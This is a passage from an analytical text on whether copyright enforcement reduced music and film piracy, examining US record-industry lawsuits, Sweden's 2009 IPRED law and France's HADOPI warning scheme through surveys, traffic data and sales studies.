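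Bachmann compared these two surveys with a third from early 2005. Each included about 1,400 to 1,550 internet users and had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. By 2005, music downloading had risen again to 22 per cent. Pew asked separately about file sharing, which barely fell during 2003. It rose from 21 per cent before the lawsuits to 24 per cent in 2005.

Among people who had been online for at least seven years, the share who shared files rose from 20 to 27 per cent during 2003, while among the newest users it fell from 17 to 12 per cent. This fits Nagin's suggestion that newcomers overestimate the risk of punishment. Bachmann concludes that the deterrent effect was wearing off. Depoorter and Vanneste (2005), in *Norms and Enforcement*, also argue that downloading recovered because people revised their estimates of the chance of getting caught. Thousands of new lawsuits were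 under way at the time, so the recovery supports the pessimists' claim that sanctions work only briefly on misuse that costs almost nothing.

Some of the rise from 14.5 to 22 per cent may have been people paying for music, which would make it weaker evidence for that claim. Pew's questions didn't separate legal from illegal files, and legal music shops had opened in the meantime. In the 2005 survey, 12 per cent of internet users said they had downloaded music from a file-sharing network and 10 per cent from a legal service such as iTunes.

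The original drop is also suspect. According to Bachmann, respondents could answer that they had downloaded music yesterday, at some time, or never. The share of people who have *ever* downloaded a song can't halve in six months. Either many people thought the question was about their current habits, or many former downloaders had stopped admitting that they had downloaded music. EFF favours the second explanation, and notes that Pew's researchers thought the publicity might have affected the answers. The market research firm NPD found that file sharing rose by 14 per cent between September and November 2003, just when Pew was finding a sharp drop.

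The third survey asked people who had given up downloading why they stopped. Only 142 people answered. Of these, 26 per cent (about 37 people) said they were afraid of getting into trouble or had heard about the lawsuits, and 10 per cent had decided that downloading was wrong. Others complained about viruses and pop-up adverts (15 per cent) or slow downloads (13 per cent). Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at EFF, told Gain it was unsurprising that people who quit would mention the lawsuits, and that the important question was how many had heard about them and carried on.

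### Growth compared with what?

EFF's case against the lawsuits rests largely on the growth of file sharing. Computer scientists at two University of California campuses measured traffic on the networks of two large internet providers from 2002 to 2004, which doesn't rely on people reporting their own behavior honestly, and found no decline. BigChampagne, a company whose figures the record labels used, reported that file-sharing traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005. The number of people on file-sharing networks at any one time reached 8.9 million that June and 10 million in May 2006. EFF describes 2007 as a year of further growth, but its average for that year, 9.35 million, is lower than the May 2006 figure.

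The RIAA replied that file sharing would otherwise have grown much faster. According to the figures it gave Gain, the number of households downloading music from these networks rose by only 13 per cent between April 2003 and March 2007, from 6.9 to 7.8 million, while the number with broadband more than doubled. File sharing therefore fell by more than 40 per cent relative to broadband connections. That ratio probably overstates the campaign's effect, because households that got broadband later may have been less interested in free songs than those that got it first.

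Both sides' figures are compatible with lawsuits that slowed the growth of file sharing and with lawsuits that did nothing. To tell which happened, we'd need to know how many Americans would have shared files if the industry had sued nobody. The campaign covered the whole country, so there were no untouched states to compare. EFF says file sharing was growing rapidly abroad, where the industry had sued far fewer people, and offers this as further proof that the lawsuits failed. But if the American lawsuits had worked, we'd expect faster growth abroad than in the US. Without comparable figures for other countries, the growth abroad is weak evidence either way.

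EFF also argued that the suits were driving people towards methods investigators couldn't see, such as encrypted networks for small groups of friends, much as the Microsoft engineers had predicted in 2002. By 2007, according to an NPD survey, copying CDs among friends accounted for 37 per cent of all music consumption, more than file sharing did. People had been copying CDs before the lawsuits too, so we can't tell from this figure how many switched because of them. But a count of Kazaa users, or even of all file sharers, leaves out a large part of the copying.

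### Did punishment teach respect for copyright?

The RIAA also defended the lawsuits as public education. In its surveys, 37 per cent of people in 2003 said it was illegal to make music available for free from a personal computer. By 2008, the RIAA said, 73 per cent thought it was illegal to download music for free. The two questions differ, so it is uncertain how much awareness increased.

Learning that an act is illegal doesn't necessarily make people think it is wrong. Depoorter and Van Hiel report that students rated the immorality of illegal downloading at an average of 4.86 in 2003 and 4.08 in 2014, on a scale from 1 to 9. The RIAA had wanted people to regard file sharing as a form of shoplifting. Researchers writing for Infojustice asked the public which kinds of copying were "reasonable" and found that people made many distinctions between private and public contexts. They concluded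 that strong moral arguments against file sharing are based on a misunderstanding of public attitudes.

Experiments conflict on whether penalties can change those attitudes. In *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, Feldman and Nadler (2005) examined which features of a law influence people's views of what is socially acceptable. They gave questionnaires to 240 undergraduates at an American public university. Some first read a university policy stating that file sharing was against the law, which had little effect on its own. When the policy also threatened official warnings and suspensions, or said the university would post offenders' names on a website, students took a more negative view of file sharing. An appeal to their sense of moral duty made no difference. The threatened penalties seem to have strengthened the norm, but they were mild, and the students were mostly predicting what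 other students would do.

Harsher penalties may strengthen opposition among people who already reject the rule. Depoorter and Vanneste found that tougher enforcement hardened experienced file sharers' belief that sharing should be legal. It didn't have this effect on people who had never shared files, but reading about enforcement strengthened their impression that everyone else was doing it.

For *Copyright Backlash*, Depoorter, Van Hiel and Vanneste (2011) surveyed 404 students who had downloaded illegally. They found that severe penalties modestly deterred the students but made the most frequent downloaders more hostile to copyright. They compared the lawsuits to Prohibition and argued that when nearly everyone breaks a rule, any punishment harsh enough to deter them also destroys support for the rule. They concluded that tougher sanctions tend to increase copying.

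The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from what students said they would do in an imaginary situation where the risk of getting caught had almost disappeared. In their later study, Depoorter and Van Hiel gave students newspaper reports about different kinds of enforcement. They then described a new program that would reduce the chance of getting caught to one in 100 million, and asked how likely the students were to download from file-sharing services in the coming years. On a 9-point scale, the average was 4.94 among students who had read about the award against Thomas and 4.91 among those who had read about the mass lawsuits. It was about half a point lower, at 4.39, among those who had read about a milder scheme in which internet providers send warnings.

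The idea makes sense under the earlier model. Suppose the lawsuits add $2 to the expected sanction, but the resentment they cause reduces the burden of guilt and disapproval by the equivalent of $1. Copying is then less attractive while the lawsuits continue, but once they stop, it is more attractive than it was before they began. Depoorter and Vanneste thought this mattered especially for copyright, because new technology repeatedly gives file sharers periods of safety.

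In another experiment, Zizzo, Fleming and Parravano tested how legal risk, moral concerns and social norms affected unlawful downloading. FutureFive, a technology news site, reported Zizzo as saying that a higher chance of punishment and a larger penalty both clearly reduced it. In a note for CREATe, a British copyright research centre, the researchers explained that they ran the experiment because earlier studies were patchy and particularly weak on causation. Their result is consistent with the backlash studies, which also found some deterrence while the threat of punishment lasted.

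## Sweden's 2009 law exposing file sharers' identities

Sweden's 2009 law provided a better test of sanctions than the American lawsuits, which had left researchers with no unaffected states for comparison. The law took effect on 1 April and made file sharers much easier to identify, while neighbouring Norway and Finland made no such change.

Sharing copyrighted music and films without permission was already illegal in Sweden, but copyright owners had no practical way to find out who was doing it. The new law is known as IPRED, after the European Union's 2004 Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement Directive. It let a copyright owner take evidence against an internet address to court, which could order the internet provider to name the customer. The owner could then send a warning or sue. The law was meant to make punishment more likely without making it more severe.

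A court would order a provider to name only people who had uploaded protected works or downloaded large amounts. In practice that covered most file sharers, because they used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also uploads pieces of it to others. The law also came amid heavy publicity. The men behind The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that had become the world's largest for BitTorrent, had gone on trial in February. On 17 April a court sentenced four of them to a year in prison each and ordered them to pay $3.6 million in damages.

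### Traffic fell overnight

Netnod runs Sweden's main internet exchange points, where providers' networks pass traffic to one another. On the day the law took effect, Netnod reported that traffic had dropped by almost 40 per cent. According to Pingdom's *Swedish anti-piracy law, two weeks on*, average traffic fell from 160 to about 100 gigabits per second and was still at that level two weeks later.

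The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of the fall the law caused. This method compares the change in a place where a rule changed with the change in similar places where it did not. They used weekly traffic at the largest internet exchange points in Sweden, Norway and Finland during 2009, and quarterly sales of music and films. The published version of their study, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), found that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16 per cent and raised music sales by 36 per cent over the first six months. Both effects then almost completely disappeared.

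An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), gives slightly different totals and more detail. It estimates that traffic fell by 18 per cent over six months, and that sales rose by 27 per cent for physical music and 48 per cent for digital music. The table shows the estimated effects by quarter.

| 2009 | Internet traffic | Physical music sales | Digital music sales |
|---|---|---|---|
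| April to June | −22.5% | +31% | +23% (not significant) |
| July to September | −14.3% | +23% | +83% |
| October to December | −1.5% (not significant) | +9% (not significant) | +100% |

The traffic estimates are fairly precise, but the sales estimates are not. The 27 per cent rise in physical sales has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Cinema ticket sales rose by an estimated 12 per cent and DVD sales by an estimated 9 per cent over the six months, but neither rise was statistically significant.

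The law probably caused the initial drop in traffic. Traffic fell on 1 April, the day the law took effect, Norway and Finland saw no similar drop, and no other week in the data brought as large a change. When Adermon and Liang repeated the analysis as if Norway had passed the law instead, they found almost no effect. They also checked whether Swedes had stocked up on films and music in March, which would have exaggerated the fall in April, and found no sign of it. The Pirate Bay verdict came too late to explain the initial drop, although it may have helped keep traffic down afterwards.

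The doubling of digital sales is harder to credit to the law. The Swedish music-streaming service Spotify was growing quickly at the time. If it would have grown faster in Sweden than in Norway and Finland anyway, that extra growth would be wrongly counted as an effect of the law. Adermon and Liang suggest that the law pushed people towards streaming and that they kept streaming out of habit. That is plausible, but three countries are too few to separate such an effect from Spotify's own success.

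### What traffic can't measure

Exchange points record how much data passes through them but not what it contains, so estimating the fall in piracy from the fall in traffic requires knowing what share of the traffic was piracy. Nobody had measured that share for Sweden. Adermon and Liang assumed it was half, because file sharing made up 53 per cent of traffic in Germany. This implies that piracy fell by about 37 per cent over the six months. The estimate would be 18 per cent if piracy made up all the traffic, and 46 per cent if it made up 40 per cent of the traffic, the smallest share that could explain the drop on the first day.

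Traffic is also a poor measure of how many people stopped. A film takes up far more data than a song, so a few thousand people who stopped downloading films could reduce traffic more than a much larger number who stopped downloading music. The sales figures are therefore a useful second measure, as they later were in France.

The biggest problem is that some of the traffic behind the recovery may have been legal. Total traffic was back on its earlier path by the end of 2009, but Spotify and a film service called Voddler were both attracting users, and streaming uses data too. If streaming grew faster in Sweden than in its neighbours, piracy could have stayed low while total traffic recovered. Adermon and Liang acknowledge this, and focus on the first six months partly because of it. Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson, sociologists of law at Lund University, go further in *Intellectual property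 law compliance in Europe* (2012), writing that much of the recovery seems to have come from a dramatic increase in streaming.

Their own surveys support them. They questioned Swedes aged 15 to 25 in early 2009, shortly before the law took effect, and again that October. Each survey had 1,047 respondents, drawn from a panel of people who took online surveys for a small fee, and nobody took part in both. The share who said they never downloaded copyrighted material illegally rose from 21.6 to 38.9 per cent, and the share who said they did so daily fell from 10.6 to 6.4 per cent. But according to the traffic data, the law's effect had almost vanished by October.

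The researchers ran the survey again in January 2012. *Online piracy, anonymity and social change* (Larsson, Svensson and de Kaminski, 2012) reports answers from 1,013 people, of whom 389 (38 per cent) said they never shared files, nearly the same share as in October 2009. The Local's *Support for file sharing remains high in Sweden* (2012), which covered the same survey, put the share of young people who shared files at 61 per cent. That is well below the 78 per cent who did so before the law, although the article described the survey as showing that file sharing had dipped and soon recovered.

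The surveys had no comparison group abroad, and young people may have become less willing to admit to file sharing. Some would also have switched to Spotify without the law. The market-research firm GfK surveyed about 1,000 Swedes aged 15 to 74 in June 2009 and again a year later. In the first survey, 60 per cent of file sharers said the law had led them to cut down or stop. In the second, of the people who said they were using file-sharing sites less for music, 56 per cent gave Spotify as a reason and 34 per cent gave the law.

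The extra traffic came back, but we don't know how much of the piracy did. The usual summary, that the law worked for six months and then failed, therefore overstates the evidence that it failed.

### A threat that nobody carried out

If piracy did recover, it was most likely because almost nothing happened to file sharers. Before the law passed, officials roughly estimated that it would produce 400 to 800 cases a year. Five audiobook publishers asked for a name on the law's first day. Four film companies went to court in late July to identify the operators of a BitTorrent site, and the record industry's trade group filed a request in December. Appeals held up all three requests, and by the autumn of 2010 no provider had handed over a name.

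The audiobook case reached Sweden's Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether IPRED was compatible with EU rules on storing communications data. In November 2011 an adviser to the European court said it was. The court had not yet ruled when Larsson and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper, three years after the law took effect.

Some providers also made identification impossible. In April 2009 Bahnhof, Alltele and Tele2 announced that they would destroy the records linking internet addresses to customers. This was legal because Swedish privacy law prohibited providers from keeping such records longer than they needed for billing. The three largest providers did not do the same.

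Even the official forecast of 800 cases a year implied a small risk. In the first GfK survey, 43 per cent of people used file-sharing sites for music at least occasionally, which would be about 3 million Swedes. Each would have faced annual odds of about 1 in 3,750, slightly lower than the odds for American file sharers during the record industry's lawsuits. So the drop on 1 April was an announcement effect, a response to news of a risk that was tiny in the forecast and turned out to be close to zero in the law's first years.

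Adermon and Liang think the effect probably faded because enforcement was weak. In their account, people overestimated the risk in April, saw that nobody was being caught, and went back to sharing. Within two weeks of the law taking effect, Daniel Westman, a researcher in law and information technology at Stockholm University, told Pingdom that the drop was temporary and that a lasting one would require convictions.

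The explanation fits Sherman's account of why police crackdowns fade, but nobody tracked from month to month how much risk Swedes thought they faced. One piece of evidence against it is that the share of young people who thought copyright enforcement laws would stop them or others from sharing files illegally rose from 28.5 per cent before the law to 38.1 per cent in October.

In the 2014 paper, as quoted by TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, the economists say that convictions seem to be "a necessary ingredient" of long-run success. This is a reasonable inference, but Sweden didn't test it. Sweden's experience shows what happens when a government announces a sanction and the courts then don't impose it. Because enforcement under IPRED had barely begun, the recovery in traffic also gives little support to the pessimists' claim that sanctions work only briefly.

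Swedish police and prosecutors got more money to pursue file sharers under criminal law. The number of specialist prosecutors grew from two in 2008 to four by 2012, and convictions for illegal file sharing reached a record in 2011. This enforcement may help explain why young people's reported file sharing stayed down, although streaming was also spreading in those years.

### Did people come to disapprove of file sharing?

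A law can reduce misuse by frightening people or by persuading them that the conduct is wrong. To find out which happened in Sweden, Svensson and Larsson measured the social norm against file sharing in both of their 2009 surveys. They asked about nine kinds of people, including mothers, friends, teachers or bosses, and neighbours. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much each would mind their downloading copyrighted files, and how much that person's opinion mattered to them. The researchers multiplied the two averages and divided by seven, so the result can be high only if other people disapprove and the respondent cares.

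Before the law, for example, mothers' disapproval averaged 2.42 and its importance 2.97, which gives a score of 1.03. Scores of 1 or below count as no norm. The overall score across all nine groups was below 1 in both surveys. An earlier Swedish study scored traffic laws on the same scale, at 3.76 for speeding, 4.38 for seat belts and 4.80 for drunk driving. Even young people who never shared files reported almost no pressure from others to abstain.

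Svensson and Larsson conclude that the law worked purely by deterrence, making some young people stop file sharing for fear of punishment without changing the norm. Deterrence is plausible, though the surveys can't rule out that some people stopped because they had found Spotify. The claim that the norm didn't change is a little too strong, because all nine groups' disapproval rose between the surveys, and so did the importance that respondents gave to each group's opinion. Mothers' score, for instance, rose from 1.03 to 1.36.

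The researchers judged these changes statistically insignificant, but they seem to have used a poor test. Their p-values match those from a standard test that treats the nine averages in each survey as unrelated observations. Such a test ignores that about a thousand people contributed to each average and that the same nine groups appear in both surveys. A better test would probably have found a small but real increase.

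The proportion of respondents who themselves thought file sharing was wrong merely because it was illegal also rose, from 24 to 30 per cent, a change that Svensson and Larsson did find significant. They suggest that the norm might gain acceptance if legal pressure continued. But the second group of respondents was a year younger on average and may have cared more about what their parents thought. Even after the rise, the norm was far weaker than the one against speeding, so it can't account for much of the fall in file sharing.

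Many Swedes also rejected the law openly. The youth wings of the political parties joined forces against it. In the European Parliament election of June 2009, two months after the law took effect, the Pirate Party, which campaigned for file sharing, won 7 per cent of the Swedish vote and a seat. The result shows that copyright enforcement was the main issue for a substantial minority. It is weaker evidence about the 93 per cent who voted for other parties. The Pirate Bay convictions had also angered file sharers only weeks before the election.

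In a 2012 statement quoted by The Local, Svensson said that he and Larsson had never seen a law with such weak support from social norms. The law briefly raised pS, the expected sanction in the earlier model, but m, the burden of guilt and disapproval, stayed close to zero. People therefore had little reason to obey the law once they stopped fearing it.

### Hiding instead of stopping

File sharers could also respond by paying for an anonymity service, such as a virtual private network (VPN), to make themselves harder to identify. The service encrypts their traffic and sends it through its own computers, so an investigator sees the service's internet address instead of theirs. A court order to their internet provider is then of little use.

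Interest in these services surged when the law took effect. *Compliance or Obscurity?* (Larsson and Svensson, 2010) reports that, according to a representative of one Swedish provider, its subscriptions nearly tripled around that time. Google searches in Sweden for Relakks, another such service, rose to almost ten times their normal level, although the peak lasted just over a month. The Pirate Bay announced its own service, mockingly called Ipredator, and received 113,000 requests to try it within two weeks of the law's start.

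Far fewer people seem to have started using anonymity services than said they would. In the survey before the law, 61 per cent of young Swedes said they would probably use one if a new law made them easier to prosecute. Six months after the law took effect, the share who used one had risen only from 8.6 to 10.2 per cent, and that rise could be due to chance.

Larsson and Svensson put more weight on people who shared files more than once a week. Use of anonymity services in this group rose from 13.2 to 23.0 per cent, and the two researchers conclude that the law drove file sharers to hide. But the number of these frequent sharers in the sample fell from 325 to 187 over the same period, so about 43 of them used anonymity services in each survey. The simplest explanation is that people without protection cut back, while those who already had it carried on. If so, the law deterred people who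 were easy to identify and had little effect on those who weren't.

Anonymity services did spread later. By January 2012, 14.9 per cent of young Swedes used one, and the share was 27.7 per cent among those who shared files more than once a week. But the clearest increases since 2009 were in groups that rarely or never shared files. Larsson and colleagues therefore think many people had other motives, such as worries about government surveillance, which Swedes were debating fiercely at the time.

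The Lund researchers also worked with The Pirate Bay on a worldwide survey, which received more than 75,000 responses in three days. *Law, Norms, Piracy and Online Anonymity* reports that 17.8 per cent of these file sharers used a VPN or similar service, and that the most frequent uploaders were more likely than average to use one. These uploaders, who supply files to everyone else, would therefore be the hardest to identify under a law like IPRED.

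## France's three-warning law and its imitators

While Sweden was making file sharers easier to identify, France was preparing a graduated response, a scheme that sends suspected infringers escalating warnings before any penalty. The law and the agency that ran it both became known as HADOPI, the agency's French initials.

The law was one side of a bargain that the French government made in November 2007 with about 45 organisations representing the largest entertainment interests. The government would set up a warning scheme, and in return the companies would try to release films online sooner and would sell French music without copy protection (Giblin, 2014, *Evaluating Graduated Response*).

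The National Assembly took up the bill in March 2009, rejected it in April and passed an amended version in May. In June the Constitutional Council, which can strike down French laws before they take effect, rejected the main part, which would have let the agency cut off people's internet access. It held that only a judge could do that. The Council accepted a revised law that autumn, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010.

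Investigators working for copyright owners collected the internet addresses of people sharing files, and the agency got the subscribers' names from their internet providers. The first warning was an email. If investigators reported the same subscriber again within six months, the agency could send a second email and a registered letter. After another report within a year, the agency could investigate and pass the case to prosecutors. A judge could then fine the subscriber up to €1,500 and suspend their internet access. The suspension could last up to a month if the subscriber had only failed to secure the connection, and up to a year if they had done the copying themselves.

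### Millions of warnings, few penalties

By about the end of 2013, the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings. Only 54 cases had led to legal action, according to *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014). Even if all 54 had ended in a €600 fine, the highest in the first four trials, the fines would have averaged little more than one cent per person warned.

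Those trials didn't make the law look threatening. A court in Belfort fined a man €150 over a Rihanna song, although his then-wife had admitted downloading music. Another court found a man guilty but imposed no penalty, because he hadn't understood the technology. A third acquitted the defendant because the agency had sent its notice too late. The fourth defendant didn't appear, and the judge fined him €600 and suspended his internet access for 15 days. This was the first disconnection any court had ordered, although the culture minister had once suggested that the law would disconnect 1,000 people a day. The government abolished the penalty before the suspension took effect.

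The president of the commission that sent the warnings argued that fewer third warnings meant the law was more effective. The record industry made the same argument, pointing out that more than nine in ten people who got a first warning never got a second. But most of them might have escaped a second warning even if they had kept sharing files. In a survey by Arnold and colleagues, about 16 per cent of file sharers had received a warning during the scheme's first 20 months. At that rate, someone who ignored a first warning and kept sharing as much as the average user would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of getting another within six months. About 10 per cent of those warned did get another, probably because heavy sharers are more likely to be caught. The figures therefore can't show whether the warnings stopped many people or none.

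Giblin, a copyright scholar at Monash University in Australia, makes the same criticism with a rougher calculation. She assumes that each person has a 12 per cent chance of getting another notice, and finds slightly more second notices than she would expect if nobody had changed their behaviour. But she gets the 12 per cent by comparing the number of notices with the number of reports from copyright owners, and investigators could report one person many times, as they did almost 150 times with the man in the Rihanna case. Her calculation can't show that the warnings failed, and she acknowledges that it depends on her assumptions.

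The agency also cited four studies that found file sharing had fallen by between 17 and 66 per cent. All four came from organisations close to copyright owners, and Giblin couldn't obtain the full studies or their methods. The head of the group that produced the 66 per cent figure claimed that nobody had downloaded a French film between May and December 2011.

### From Hadopi to Arcom

After François Hollande won the presidency in 2012, his government commissioned a review from Pierre Lescure, a former head of the broadcaster Canal+. Lescure concluded in May 2013 that the law might have reduced file sharing, but that people had mostly moved to other pirate sources rather than to legal ones. He recommended cutting the maximum fine to €60 and ending suspensions. The government kept the €1,500 fine but abolished suspension for people who had merely failed to secure their connection.

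In 2022 the agency merged with the broadcasting regulator to form Arcom, which still runs the warning scheme. State subsidy makes up 99 per cent of Arcom's income, according to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. Electron Libre's *“Disinformation,” “hate,” “systemic risks”* reports that Arcom's plan for 2026 to 2028 continues a shift towards regulating online platforms.

The courts have also weakened the scheme. In April 2024 the European Union's Court of Justice allowed France to match internet addresses to names for the early warnings, subject to safeguards, but required approval from a court or another independent body before the agency could do so at the third stage. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, told the prime minister to repeal several provisions of an anti-piracy decree without delay. Rees (2026), in *Hadopi*, reported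 in September that the prime minister still hadn't acted. Musset (2026), in *Piratage*, reported that four associations had gone back to court to make the government comply.

News of the ruling may have weakened deterrence, the reverse of an announcement effect. Godard (2026), in *Téléchargement illégal en France*, told readers of an iPhone news site that they had risked nothing since 30 April. That claim goes too far, because unauthorised copying is still illegal, but a reader who believed it would no longer fear a penalty.

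The Conseil d'État has ruled more favourably on Arcom's powers over intermediaries, the firms whose services carry the misuse. In July it confirmed that Arcom can order technical firms such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, to block pirate sites (Musset, *Le Conseil d'État tranche*, 2026). Arcom's latest survey found that a quarter of French internet users get cultural or sports content illegally. *Arcom* (Satellifacts, 2026) describes that share as fairly stable, although people's methods are changing and social networks have made access easier.

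### Music sales rose before anyone got a warning

The best evidence that the law changed behaviour comes from iTunes, Apple's music shop. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) uses weekly iTunes sales figures from the four major record labels for July 2008 to May 2011. It compares France with the UK, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Spain, using difference-in-differences. It uses Google searches for "HADOPI" to estimate when the French became aware of the law. Those searches jumped in March 2009, as the National Assembly took up the bill, and rose to higher peaks in April and May.

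Until that March, French sales followed the same path as sales in the other five countries. They then pulled ahead, and over the next two years the French bought about 22.5 per cent more songs than if sales had kept pace with those countries. Album sales rose by about 25 per cent. The agency didn't send a warning until 18 months after the rise began, so if the law caused the rise, people were responding to the news and not to the warnings.

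When only one country passes a law, the usual formulas can make the estimate of its effect look too certain. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test, repeating the analysis five times, each time pretending that a different control country had passed the law, and comparing the French result with the five false ones. They put the probability of getting such an extreme result by chance at about 3 per cent, but this assumes that the false results follow a particular bell-shaped curve. Without that assumption, the test shows only that France ranked first of six countries, which would happen by chance one time in six.

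Danaher and colleagues also checked whether sales had risen most in the most heavily pirated genres. They found that sales rose 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, 17 per cent for rock and pop, and only 7 per cent for classical, folk, jazz and Christian music, which people rarely pirated. We'd expect this pattern if pirates had started to buy music, and a general promotion of iTunes in France would not easily explain it. However, the estimates for each genre are so imprecise that the differences could be due to chance.

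The record industry had a stake in the findings. The four labels supplied the data, and the industry's international trade group, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. The researchers disclose both facts and say they did the research independently.

The newspaper Le Monde suggested that the spread of the iPhone might instead explain the rise in French iTunes sales. iPhone owners tend to buy music from iTunes, and French sales tracked Google searches for "iPhone" better than searches for "HADOPI". In a reply, Danaher, Smith and Telang pointed out that this would matter only if iPhones had spread faster in France than in the control countries. Market data showed that the share of people with Apple devices grew by nearly the same amount in both between 2008 and 2009. It grew most in Spain, where iTunes sales did not rise meaningfully compared with the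 other control countries. These figures largely rule out the iPhone explanation, although the researchers accept that something else peculiar to France in early 2009 could have raised sales.

Giblin objects that the French music market as a whole did no better after the law. It shrank by 2.7 per cent in 2011 and 2.9 per cent in 2012, compared with 1 per cent in 2009 and 3.1 per cent in 2010. But Danaher and colleagues date the rise in iTunes sales to March 2009, so her baseline years already include it. About 80 per cent of French music sales were still physical in 2011, so even a large rise on iTunes would have changed the total only slightly.

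The extra iTunes sales were worth an estimated €13.8 million a year, if independent labels gained as much as the majors. Apple kept about 30 per cent, leaving roughly €9.7 million for artists and labels. Running the agency reportedly cost about €12 million a year. The sales estimate leaves out CDs, films and other online shops, so the law could still have been worth the money to copyright owners as a group. However, internet providers also bore costs.

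### Why a free first warning might deter nobody

Arnold and colleagues set out a theory of why a warning scheme might fail to keep people from starting to share files. They assume the first detection brings only a warning and the second brings a fine. The scheme does not cover some sources of pirated material, such as direct-download websites.

Suppose someone gets a benefit of u a month from sharing files on a monitored network alongside other sources, and would get u₀ a month from the other sources alone. They think the monthly chance of detection is q, and they discount future benefits at a monthly rate of r. If they plan to quit after the first warning, the value of starting is

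V = u₀/r + (u − u₀)/(r + q)

The first term is what the person would get without ever using the monitored network. The second is the extra benefit from using it until a warning arrives. A higher risk of detection reduces this benefit but can never make it negative, so the person starts using the network however high they think the risk is. If file sharing is worth an extra €5 a month and r is 1 per cent, the extra benefit is worth €167 when the monthly risk is 2 per cent and €24 when it is 20 per cent.

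After the warning, the next detection would bring a fine of F. The person should then continue only if the monthly benefit, u − u₀, exceeds the expected monthly fine, qF. The French law required the agency to monitor people at random, so the agency couldn't follow Kleiman's advice to concentrate enforcement by watching people more closely once it had warned them. This made the fine less likely than it could have been.

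The perceived risk should still affect how much people copy before the first warning. Each extra file makes a warning likely to arrive sooner, and the warning ends the benefit. If x is the amount copied, the best amount is where

u′(x) = q′(x)(u − u₀)/(r + q)

The left side is the benefit from copying slightly more, and the right side is the expected loss from receiving the warning sooner. If someone doubles their estimate of the risk at every level of copying, the right side increases, so they copy less.

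The theory also implies that making legal music cheaper could increase copying by people who haven't yet had a warning. Better legal services increase u₀, so these people lose less if a warning makes them quit, and they have less reason to be careful. Closing unmonitored pirate sites would have the opposite effect. Arnold and colleagues had no data to test either prediction.

The prediction that nobody is deterred from starting assumes that a warning is painless and that starting takes no effort. But the warning email went to whoever paid for the connection, who might be the file sharer's parent, and a teenager might fear that more than a fine. And if learning to share files took €50 worth of effort, the person in the example would start when the monthly risk was 2 per cent but not when it was 20 per cent. The prediction becomes more accurate as misuse gets easier.

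If a scheme like this covered sexual deepfakes, each person who made them could harm somebody before facing any penalty.

### What French internet users thought the risk was

To test the theory, Arnold and colleagues used a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users. Of these, 22 per cent used monitored file-sharing networks, and 30 per cent used direct-download sites or other unmonitored sources. On average, respondents thought someone who downloaded illegally had a 36 per cent chance of getting caught. This is far higher than the estimates of the American students whom Depoorter and Van Hiel surveyed, although getting caught in France usually meant only an email.

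Many also overestimated what the agency monitored. Two-thirds wrongly believed that it monitored direct downloads, 37 per cent streaming, and 12 per cent offline file swaps, for example on a memory stick. These mistakes should have made the law a stronger deterrent.

People who perceived the risk as 10 percentage points higher were 1 percentage point less likely to use the monitored networks. But causation could run the other way, as Nagin warned about such surveys. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that should affect file sharing only by changing how risky people think it is. They chose the mistaken belief that the agency monitored offline swapping. With this correction, the link was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect.

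Their results don't justify such a firm conclusion. The corrected estimate is about five times larger than the original, and implies that 10 points of extra perceived risk would reduce the share of people using the networks by 5 points, which is a lot when only 22 per cent used them. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could plausibly be anything from an 11-point fall to a 1-point rise, so the survey can't rule out a large deterrent effect, even though it didn't find one.

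The survey also didn't confirm the theory's other prediction. Among people who shared files, those who perceived more risk didn't share significantly less often. But respondents chose from only three frequencies, so the survey would not have detected people who took fewer files but still logged on every week.

The evidence that people moved to unmonitored sources is also suggestive at best. Across the whole sample, Arnold and colleagues found no sign that people used direct downloads in place of file sharing. Among the 41 per cent with many friends or relatives who pirated, those who used direct downloads were somewhat less likely to use the monitored networks. The researchers infer that these people knew what the agency could see and switched to avoid it. This is plausible, because friends can explain which sites are safe, but a survey from a single month can't show whether people switched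 because of the law or had preferred direct downloads all along.

Giblin cites an earlier survey by researchers at the University of Rennes, who telephoned 2,000 people at the end of 2009. They found that piracy had increased by 3 per cent overall, as people moved from file sharing to streaming and file-hosting sites. The agency hadn't yet sent any warnings, so this shift, like the rise in iTunes sales, may have begun with news of the law.

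### Can both studies be right?

Danaher and colleagues found that the law increased sales, while Arnold and colleagues found no clear sign that fear of detection reduced file sharing. To reconcile the two results, Arnold and colleagues suggest that publicity about the law taught people about legal ways to buy music. The timing makes official education a less likely cause, because the agency didn't start its campaigns until 2010, a year after sales rose. News reports in 2009 could have told people about iTunes, but they were mostly about a controversial plan to cut off people's internet access.

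A simpler possibility is that the law frightened a small number of people into buying a lot of music. Sales rose by about 90,000 songs a week. France had at least 40 million internet users, and if 22 per cent of them shared files, there were about 9 million file sharers. If just 1 per cent of those had stopped and bought one song a week instead, they would account for the whole rise. A survey of 2,000 people would include only four or five of them, too few to detect. The 22.5 per cent rise in iTunes sales is therefore compatible with almost no change in the number of people who pirated music.

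The effect may also have faded before the survey. In spring 2009 people were hearing that pirates would lose their internet access, but by May 2012 they had seen twenty months of emails and no convictions. iTunes sales in France seem to have moved back towards those in the control countries by 2011, although Danaher and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was more than chance.

A later study offers some evidence that the effect faded. Ruben Savelkoul, a researcher at KU Leuven, compared French sales of digital songs with those in Belgium and the Netherlands. According to TorrentFreak, he found that the law increased sales for all kinds of artists, but most of all for superstars. The effect weakened over time except for bigger artists. Savelkoul used mostly different control countries from Danaher and colleagues and also found a rise in sales, which makes their result more credible.

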